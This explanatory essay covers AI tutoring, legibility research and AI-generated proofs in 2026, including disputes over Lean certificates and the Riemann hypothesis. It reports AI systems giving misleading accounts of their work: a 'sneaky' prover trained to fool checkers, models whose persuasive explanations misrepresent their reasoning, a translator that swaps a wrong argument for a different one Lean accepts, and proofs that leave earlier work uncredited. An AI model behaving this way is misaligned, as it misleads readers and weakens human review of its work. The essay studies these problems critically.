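In all these studies, people learned mainly by watching moves or trying them out. An AI tutor can also explain in words, which should help with lessons that people can't learn by watching.

Explanations in words do not always help, though. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) reports trials in which people learned simple two-player games, some with the help of rules that a program had derived. Compared with people who learned alone, those given rules played significantly better when the rules fell within certain limits, which the paper calls a "cognitive window", and significantly worse when they fell outside them.

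*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes two limits on when explanations help people learn. An explanation does harm if the learner has to search through more possible rules than working memory can handle. It doesn't help if applying it takes as much mental effort as a solution that needs less background knowledge. For example, a correct twelve-step strategy is useless to someone who can get the same result by counting. Both limits depend on the learner, so an explanation that suits a grandmaster may hinder a beginner.

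A tutor therefore has to fit its explanations to someone less capable, and researchers have tried to train models to do this. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. It also trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that would fool it. Over repeated rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

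Kirchner and colleagues then gave the solutions to people with limited time to check them. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the provers had trained only against a small model. This makes it plausible to use a weak model in place of human readers, who are slow and expensive. They use "legibility" to mean clear, easily checked reasoning, which is narrower than understanding a system. Someone can confirm each step of a solution without seeing why anyone would think of it, or how to solve the next problem.

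People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Practice in writing for a limited reader had made the wrong answers more convincing, and a reader who sees only one solution is not told which prover wrote it. This is direct evidence for the old worry that fluent explanations may persuade people without informing them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that language models can give persuasive explanations that misrepresent the basis of their conclusions. A student may reach the right answer through such an explanation and still learn nothing true about the model. Keil's experiments with zips and can openers suggest that her own confidence is little protection.

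The usual reply is that understanding can be tested without relying on the explanation or on how satisfied the learner feels. Michie had already suggested this with his ultra-strong standard, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes testing whether people can correctly use what the machine has taught them. Michie offered no way to measure this, according to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023). The natural measure is how much better people do with the explanation than without it.

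*The What, the Why, and the How* states Michie's standard in terms of the joint performance of the user and the machine, which can rise while the user learns nothing. A student who copies answers from a chatbot will get good marks while she has it, and a trial that lets her use it during the test will count this as success. To measure what she understands, a trial has to take the tutor away, set new problems, and compare her with students who spent the same time on the same material without it. The grandmasters faced new puzzles without AlphaZero's help, but the study had no comparison group. The network experiment had a comparison group, and its later players had no machine to help them.

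A test of this kind also needs correct answers that do not come from the tutor. Games provide them, because a bad strategy eventually loses or scores fewer points. If only the machine can answer a question, a learner who agrees with it on new cases may have learned its mistakes as well as its insights. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof regardless of who or what wrote it, although people still have to understand the proof before they can use its ideas.

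## Two AI results in mathematics, one absorbed and one disputed

A mathematical proof derives a claim from definitions and from claims that mathematicians already accept. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even. An even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers are 2a and 2b. Their sum, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), is also twice a whole number. A reader who follows this proof knows that the claim holds for every pair of even numbers, and why.

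Research proofs can run to hundreds of pages. They skip steps that specialists find obvious, and referees sometimes miss errors in them. In formal verification, a computer checks that every step follows from stated definitions and axioms. Lean is a programming language and proof checker for this purpose. In Lean, the claim about even numbers looks like this:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ) :
  (∃ a : ℤ, m = 2 * a) → (∃ b : ℤ, n = 2 * b) → (∃ c : ℤ, m + n = 2 * c)
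```

Here ℤ is the set of whole numbers, ∃ means "there is" and → means "implies". The author then writes a proof, which must supply a + b as the value of c. A small program called the kernel checks the proof. An author who cannot yet prove a step writes "sorry" in its place, so anyone can find the gaps by searching the file for that word.

The kernel does not check whether the statement is the one the author meant. If the author lets a, b and c be fractions by mistake, every whole number counts as even. For example, 3 is twice 1.5. Lean would still accept a proof of this theorem, which is true but no longer about even numbers.

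Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean is slow for people, but AI systems can now do much of this translation, called autoformalization. The same system can therefore produce both a proof and a Lean certificate for it, which is a file that anyone can run through the checker.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. On a square grid with a spacing of 1, most points have four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. On a grid with a spacing of one-fifth, most points have twelve others at distance 1, because 3² + 4² = 5², and the number of pairs rises to about 6n. With finer grids chosen in this way, Erdős made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε)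 once n is large enough.

The unit distance conjecture is false. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found, for some fixed ε above 0, arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. The same day nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, published a short, simplified version of the disproof, which they had checked themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

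Each point of a square grid corresponds to a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Two points are 1 apart if their difference has size 1, as (3 + 4i)/5 does on the finer grid. The model replaced these numbers with larger number systems in which each number has f different complex values. It built the point set by taking the numbers whose values all lie within fixed bounds and plotting one value of each. In the systems that the proof uses, if one value of a number has size 1, all its values do. Adding such a number to one in the set therefore moves every value by only 1, so the result is often still in the set, and the two plotted points are exactly 1 apart.

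The set has roughly Cᶠ points, and each has about uᶠ partners at distance 1, where u is above 1. That makes about (uC)ᶠ/2 pairs. If we ignore the factor of a half, this is n raised to the power 1 + log u / log C, where n = Cᶠ is the number of points. The exponent stays above 1 as f grows, provided that u and C stay fixed. The hard part is finding number systems with ever larger f that keep u and C fixed, and for this the proof relies on theorems that Golod and Shafarevich published in the 1960s.

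After reading the model's proof, Will Sawin noticed that it used many prime numbers where one is enough. Alon and colleagues could not determine why the model had also used a type of number system that made the notation more awkward. Besides checking the argument, they traced its main ideas to earlier work and worked out an explicit exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With that exponent, n would need roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^(1+ε) reached twice n. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014114. The best known upper limit on the exponent is still 4/3, from 1984.

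As with the experts behind the diabetes drug, the nine authors understood the proof as a group, and not all of them could follow the whole of it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote in his part of *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that he did not know enough algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. He asked Sawin which hints an expert would have needed to find it.

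In the same paper, Thomas Bloom explained why people had missed the construction. To find it, someone would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect a generalised grid to work, and know the relevant number theory. Bloom concluded, with some reservations, that the proof had taught mathematicians something about the problem. It showed that number theory had more to offer discrete geometry than people had suspected, but it brought no powerful new geometric tools.

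Within about a week, human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. This is a good sign that they had understood the ideas behind it.

The proof now also has Lean versions. The one in *Beyond the Library* (2026) is 14,831 lines long and assumes two older theorems. The researchers compared the statements of these theorems with the original sources by hand.

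### Ten certificates and one objection

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed on 1 August 2026, with results on problems ranging from sphere packing in high dimensions to the hardness of a lattice problem that matters for cryptography. According to OpenAI, the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then wrote a Lean certificate for each argument.

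*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), a preprint comparing the May and August releases, calls the certificates close to exemplary. They contain no unproved steps and use only the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library. OpenAI also set them up for rechecking with a second, independent kernel, a sensible precaution because a bug in one kernel could let a false proof through. But the project's own records list its review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that the recorded reviewer was another AI system.

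The fourth result concerns groups. A group is a collection of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where every combination can be undone. The numbers 0 to 3 can be written as the binary pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. They form a group if we add them with carrying, so that 01 + 01 = 10, and drop anything that overflows. They also form a group if we add each digit separately without carrying, so that 01 + 01 = 00. The two groups are different because only in the second does every element added to itself give 00.

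Mathematicians can build a von Neumann algebra from any group, but the algebra can lose information about the group. For example, the two groups of four elements have the same algebra, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that the algebra does determine the group if the group meets two conditions. First, the group must be infinite, and every element except the identity must have infinitely many conjugates, which are roughly its counterparts elsewhere in the group (this condition is abbreviated ICC). Second, the group must have Kazhdan's property (T), a technical form of rigidity.

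Refuting the conjecture requires two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra. OpenAI claimed infinitely many. Its construction extends the trick with carrying. Each group combines a commutative part with a second group that acts on it, and the acting group is always the same. In one case, adding any element of the commutative part to itself gives zero, while in another, some elements give zero only when four copies are added together. No element of the acting group except the identity gives the identity when repeatedly combined with itself, so the combined groups differ too.

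J. L. Nielsen published a critique within a day. According to a Chinese-language report, *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), Nielsen traced the 37,000 lines of Lean code and argued that one of the groups met neither condition. He objected that the lemmas used to prove ICC concerned a transformed version of the group and did not directly cover the elements that mattered. He conceded that he had not independently checked a second group and that the code might well prove it ICC.

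Nielsen wrote his objections in Lean too. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, was still sharing the critique on 13 September. According to the accompanying abstract, the objections compile without errors or gaps and the conjecture remains open.

So both sides had Lean certificates. Unless Lean has a fault or one side relies on an extra assumption, Lean cannot prove both a statement and its opposite, so the two certificates must be for different formal statements. At least one of those statements does not mean what its author thinks it means, and rerunning the checker cannot show which.

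A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. Kallel and El Louadi also report that the critique appeared to be machine-generated and that the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right. Four weeks after the announcement, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had publicly settled the dispute.

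Since then the evidence has turned against the conjecture. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a different pair of groups, found mainly by GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools under Zhou's guidance. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement, then revised and checked the argument and received comments from specialists. The paper compares the two constructions and treats OpenAI's as a valid counterexample. Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, an entry in the reference work MathWorld, also records the conjecture as disproved.

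*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) counts the conjecture as confirmed to be false, but nobody has independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family. The dispute now matters less for the conjecture, since a single valid pair refutes it. But Zhou's proof does not show that OpenAI's Lean statement has the right meaning.

### Steps, meaning and importance

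Kallel and El Louadi distinguish three layers in the claim that someone has verified a proof. The first is whether the steps follow, which the kernel checks. The second is whether the formal statement expresses the original question, and the third is whether the result matters, which includes whether it is new. The dispute over Connes's conjecture is about the second layer, though mathematicians also complained about novelty.

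Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that the model presented as its own but that came from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator. He told Scientific American that the failure to credit earlier work looked systematic and pointed to misconduct (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). Another of the ten results shows that some groups cannot be faithfully approximated, in a particular sense, by simpler ones. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI first announced that these problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and later changed the wording.

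Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper, and blamed the publicity. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine authors, had made a similar complaint after the May result, saying that the model's proof left similar ideas in the literature uncredited. She told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that this would be professional malpractice in a person who knew of those ideas. Even when a certificate is perfect, missing citations make a proof harder to understand, because readers don't learn of the earlier papers or the people who could explain the borrowed steps.

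Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can check, even in principle, whether a formal statement has the right meaning. They take the argument from the philosopher James Fetzer, who wrote in 1988 about proofs that software works. Such a proof relates one formal object to another. It cannot show that a formal description fits the physical machine running the program, because that fit is not a formal relation.

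In mathematics, the informal question plays the role of the machine. A program can check that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q only by comparing S with a formal version of Q, S′. But then somebody has to check that S′ expresses Q, which is the original problem again. So at some point a person has to judge whether a formal sentence means what mathematicians mean by the question.

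The regress shows that formal proof alone cannot settle what a statement means, but it leaves open whether a person must make the final judgement. A language model can also compare a Lean statement with the papers that define its terms and give an opinion. Like a specialist's opinion, the model's would not be a proof. Whether to rely on the model depends on how often it is right, which people can measure against cases they have already settled.

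*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro repaired after an AI referee, OSVerify, found a major error. ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong in three more reviews, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. The case suggests that one AI reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a proof is correct. It does not directly measure how well these systems judge meaning, because they were looking for faulty steps in ordinary mathematical text.

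Programs can also catch some errors of meaning by testing definitions. If a definition of even numbers mistakenly allows half of the number to be a fraction, 3 counts as even, and an attempt to prove that it is not even will fail, exposing the mistake. For Connes's conjecture, someone could ask for proofs that well-known ICC groups satisfy the local definition and that well-known exceptions do not. A person still has to know the right answers, but knowing that 3 is odd is much easier than judging a whole page of definitions.

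People also sometimes get the meaning wrong. Kallel and El Louadi give an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof's bound on density contains a constant that may differ from one packing to the next, but the intended claim needs a single constant for all packings. The two claims differ in the same way as "everyone has a mother" and "someone is everyone's mother". The team made this error even though it was neither rushed nor careless. Such errors are not rare. 梦晨 reports that an audit of five common collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, including counterexamples and empty theorems, all of which had passed the machine's checks.

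### More claims than readers

The amount of text is not the main obstacle. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proof and 55.6 kilobytes of statements in OpenAI's files. The kernel checks the proofs, so a person checking the meaning needs to read only the statements, which are about a quarter of one per cent of the code. The statement about Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long.

But those lines are hard to judge. Lean has a shared library of definitions that many mathematicians have used and corrected. The August statements use this library but also define 218 terms of their own. The statement about Connes's conjecture has 22 local definitions, including its own versions of ICC, property (T) and the von Neumann algebra. Its version of property (T) considers only spaces from one of the levels into which Lean sorts its objects. That may be harmless, but only someone who knows both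 von Neumann algebras and Lean can tell. The lattice result has 40 local definitions, including its own versions of theoretical computers and of NP, a standard class of problems.

Kallel and El Louadi think that even a careful reading of the Connes statement could not settle the dispute, because Nielsen's objection concerns how the proof applies its lemmas to the groups it constructs. That seems too pessimistic. If the statement asserts only that suitable groups exist, an auditor only has to settle whether its 22 definitions are right. If they are, the kernel has already established that such groups exist, and those groups would refute the conjecture even if the accompanying manuscript described them wrongly.

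The wider worry is that AI systems will produce claims faster than specialists can audit what they mean. If a claim costs g to produce, a laboratory can produce its budget divided by g. If auditing a claim's meaning takes a hours and a field's specialists have H hours a month, they can audit H/a claims a month. AI systems push g towards zero, while a and H hardly change.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 people know both a field and Lean, and each can spare four hours a month. If one audit takes 40 hours, their combined 80 hours allow two audits a month. A laboratory that spends $20,000 a month at $2,000 a claim produces ten a month. After a year, it has published 120 certified claims, 96 of them unaudited. If one statement in twenty is wrong, about five of those 96 are wrong, and nobody knows which. If the price falls to $200 a claim, the laboratory produces 100 a month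 and the specialists can audit 2% of them. If better tools halve the audit time, they can audit 4%.

Before automatic checking, a referee who read a proof line by line also noticed whether the statement made sense. The kernel makes that reading unnecessary, so nobody checks whether the statement makes sense unless someone arranges for it separately.

The model assumes that every claim needs an audit. If only two of the laboratory's ten claims matter to anyone, the 20 specialists can keep up, although someone has to spend time deciding which two. Kallel and El Louadi also accept that their assumption of fixed expertise holds for years rather than decades. The shortage in August was also only partial, since *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* draws on 18 assessments of individual chapters. One specialist asked for major revision of the chapter on the volume of convex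 bodies. Another apparent error arose because extracting the text from the PDF had removed a bar over a symbol.

Their contrast between May and August has another weakness. They write that mathematicians digested the unit distance proof "within a day", but Gowers recalls hearing about it on a video call, and he and his co-authors got an email about it the next morning. Their paper came out on the day of the announcement, so Gowers and his co-authors must have had the proof beforehand. The difference is therefore partly due to preparation, and OpenAI could have asked specialists in von Neumann algebras to read the 223 lines before publishing them.

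Terence Tao warned at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that proofs could go from scarce to overabundant, with results arriving faster than people can process them. Gowers is more worried about the readers. According to The Decoder, he fears that fewer people will spend years acquiring deep expertise, and that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously while no human community truly understands it. In the invented example, this would mean that the 20 specialists became ten while the laboratory still produced ten claims a month.

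## AI proofs that mathematicians cannot yet read, September to November 2026

The dispute over Connes's conjecture was about what a formal statement meant. Even when people agree on the statement, the proof they are reading may not be the one Lean has checked. This began to matter for a famous problem in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

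The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI claimed that blow-up can happen, and published a written proof along with a Lean version. The work took a large swarm of AI agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

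### A wrong argument with a valid certificate

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared parts of the two versions and found that they contain different arguments. They introduce the problem with some school algebra. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and suppose we want to show that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. A wrong proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative for these values of x. But at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1, so the factorisation is wrong. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1, so the claim is true even though the argument for it was not.

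The researchers gave the incorrect argument to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The model instead returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only the incorrect argument and the certificate could easily conclude that a computer had verified the incorrect argument.

This happens because the system keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. The process doesn't reward keeping the original reasoning, and if that reasoning is wrong, the system has to depart from it to finish. That is fine for someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true, but not for someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its steps.

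### Four derivatives or five

Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's written proof concerns a smooth function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. The goal is to find another such function, G, whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F, and to show that G is not too rough. The written version bounds the derivatives of G up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean version needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

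To see where these numbers come from, write F as a sum of waves, where |k| measures how rapidly a wave oscillates. If the derivatives of F up to order r are bounded, the height of a wave is at most a constant times 1/|k|ʳ. Taking m derivatives of G can multiply this by |k|ᵐ. Getting from F to G can cost one more factor of |k|, because some waves barely change in the chosen direction and we have to divide by that small rate of change. The powers of |k| left over are:

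written proof: (m + 4) − m − 1 = 3

Lean proof: (m + 5) − m − 1 = 4

The total over all waves must be finite. In two dimensions, the number of waves with |k| near n grows in proportion to n, so a leftover factor of 1/|k|³ gives a sum like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. By this count, four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose result that requires one more derivative than the lemma needs.

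The Lean lemma is weaker than the written one because it assumes more about F. The Lean proof still reaches the final theorem, but Lean never checked the four-derivative version, so a mathematician who used that version in another paper would be relying on the written argument alone.

The second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the proof uses to show that two solutions are the same. The written bound depends on the size of the difference between the two flows. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and neither bound can easily replace the other. The written proof also cites an earlier theorem at this point, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact.

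When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes, but checking its answers by hand took them much longer. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalizations of "the results presented in" the written papers, which does not necessarily mean that the Lean code follows the same arguments. But lemmas are also results, and in these two cases the Lean result differs from the written one.

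### What no translator can always do

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation can be. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. If the book then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark, because r does not exist either. But the library function that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, so the remark amounts to 4 = 4 and Lean accepts it.

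In this example, n clearly does not exist, but other equations are much harder to settle. According to the theorem, when the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n, no program can decide for every such definition whether n exists. This would be true even if the program were given a complete list of which other programs eventually stop, which no program can compute. More elaborate definitions make the task harder still, without limit. So no program can return either a faithful translation or a justified refusal for every possible text.

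This result concerns the worst case. It does not show that ordinary papers contain such definitions, and neither mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof came from one. It also does not rule out a translator that handles nearly everything mathematicians write and returns "I don't know" for the rest. By a similar theorem, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, yet people regularly prove that particular programs do. Human translators have no general method for handling such definitions either, so the result is not a reason to prefer them.

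Meta's experience is better evidence of how translation goes in practice. In the spring of 2026, the company claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It reported that its system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, writing in the Lean community's forum, said he could not find a single one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

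### 722 manuscripts in a day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It had given its model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt, but it did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

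The release included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers cannot solve quickly even approximately. Other papers claimed to settle the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction, and a 1940s question about the von Neumann algebras of free groups. Another claimed to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims at the time of the release, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Engadget wrote that OpenAI's advisory group had confirmed the results, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them.

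OpenAI made its first corrections the next day. It removed three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others to repair arguments or clarify their conditions (Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). It had already warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors, and it promised to keep earlier versions public. A Lean version would not necessarily have exposed the sign error because, as with the polynomial, the system might have corrected the sign while translating and left the mistake in the manuscript.

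Sources differ on how much of the release was formally checked. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, say that Lean had verified 162 of the 722 papers, or 22%. Techno-Science says that about 42% of the main results had been formalized. If each family has one main result, 42% is about 156 results, so the two figures may describe nearly the same set. On either count, more than half of the release depended on written proofs that nobody outside OpenAI had yet had time to check.

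### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem that was stronger than OpenAI's, but the Riemann proof drew more attention (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

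Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have real part ½. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion can be wrong by at most about a million. Alpöge also claimed a proof of a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help count the primes in regular sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The claim does not cover all the wider families of functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

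Alpöge published a four-page statement and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no conventional proof (HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*). His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). He later said the page count was a joke, though he may not have meant that seriously, so it is a poor measure of the proof's length.

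The formal checks were unusually thorough. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct the next day, after dozens of people recompiled it without finding an error (unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)). Sutherland, who had urged caution about OpenAI's results, compiled every file and ran the proof through three other checkers, one of which took only three and a quarter minutes. He found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

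It was also much easier than in August to settle what the statement meant. OpenAI had written 22 definitions of its own for its statement about Connes's conjecture, whereas Alpöge proved a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. If that statement is right, so is OpenAI's October claim that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, even if the October manuscript's proof is wrong.

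Some doubt remains about the software. Separately written kernels are unlikely to share a bug, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But DeMillo and Lipton describe a case from the summer of 2026 in which Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved claim about a simple rule for whole numbers. One of the checkers that Sutherland later used, nanoda, missed the error too. The Riemann proof passed more checkers, though, and reached a conclusion that most mathematicians already expected, so a shared error seems unlikely here.

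On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. It will consider awarding the prize only after a proof has been published in a qualifying outlet, mathematicians have generally accepted it, and at least two years have passed since publication, a wait that computer verification does not shorten.

### Bad writing and hard ideas

Bad writing accounted for much of the proof's 17 million lines. Alpöge said the code was "full of garbage obviously", and it soon shrank to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 with extreme compression, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Compressed code can be even harder to read line by line. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and said Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first.

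Editing cannot remove the difficulty of the ideas. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's statement, which traces the proof to an argument that Stepanov used for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by finding a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most ten solutions.

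Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers, because mathematicians detect them by taking derivatives and a whole number has no derivative. Alpöge says he and Claude drew on ideas from a simpler case to try chaining theta lifts instead. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another, and each lift stands in for one repetition. To study the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians. A specialist can recognise the idea as new without yet being able to explain why the chain works.

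Alpöge set the direction of the research, which took about six weeks. He said that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that the proof uses methods outside his field that he does not fully understand. Brian Conrad of Stanford University told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release the proof in that state. Terence Tao was less critical, saying that the proof would take time to digest but that there was at least a human author to consult.

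Human mathematicians also write proofs that others struggle to read. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof without AI. Masullo's manuscript was 940 pages long and, by his own account, far from ready. Unlike readers of Alpöge's proof, Masullo's readers can ask him what he meant by a step, and he should be able to answer, but they have no Lean version for checking whether the step is right.

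Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the computer checks and published a draft explaining the methods. Defector reported soon afterwards that some Fields medallists were starting to understand the proof.

### What an unread proof is good for

DeMillo and Lipton would not call Alpöge's original files a proof, because they think something that people cannot read "fails to function as a proof". They first made this kind of argument in 1979, with Alan Perlis, against the idea that formal proof could establish that software was correct. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by criticising its proof, simplifying it, generalising it and using it elsewhere. A certificate gives them only one bit of information, verified or not verified.

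The history of Euler's formula supports them. The formula says that the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a solid satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians argued over such exceptions for about a century before they had a satisfactory definition of the solids the formula covers. A computer could have certified the formula for one fixed definition, but that would not have shown them that they needed a better one.

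Still, knowing only that a statement is true can be very useful. Many theorems begin "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true". Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers, for example, is guaranteed to be correct if the hypothesis holds. Anyone can now rely on that guarantee without reading Alpöge's code. DeMillo and Lipton reply, correctly, that a theorem with an "if" in it is valid whether or not the condition holds, but that doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the test works. They also predicted that formal provers would always report failure for truly interesting theorems, and the Riemann proof is a clear counterexample.

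Their argument is more persuasive as a claim about attention. Readers have limited time, and a company that publishes hundreds of manuscripts at once has no right to it. DeMillo and Lipton suggest that the company pick one result, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send somebody who can defend the definitions and answer questions from the audience. That would test whether anyone understands the proof, which rerunning Lean does not.

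According to DeMillo and Lipton, Tao also thinks mathematics has put too much weight on solving problems and too little on explaining and absorbing the solutions. He warns that a solution can "contaminate" a problem if it has not been digested, meaning simplified and connected to what others know, because people lose the incentive to look for a more illuminating route. DeMillo and Lipton think he underrates existing practice. Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg won great credit for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after others had proved it. But the earlier proofs were readable, so mathematicians knew what a better one would have to improve on. If Tao is right, the people who digest a machine's proof deserve credit comparable to that for the solution.

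OpenAI says it published the results to advance human knowledge, and that it plans to pay for workshops and conferences where people can study major AI results (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026). Its advisers had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to include the model, prompts and computing used, and not to turn the results into marketing (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). In September OpenAI had claimed to have solved more than 100 problems without saying which ones. If it had continued to withhold the results, mathematicians starting on an open problem could not have known whether OpenAI already had a solution.

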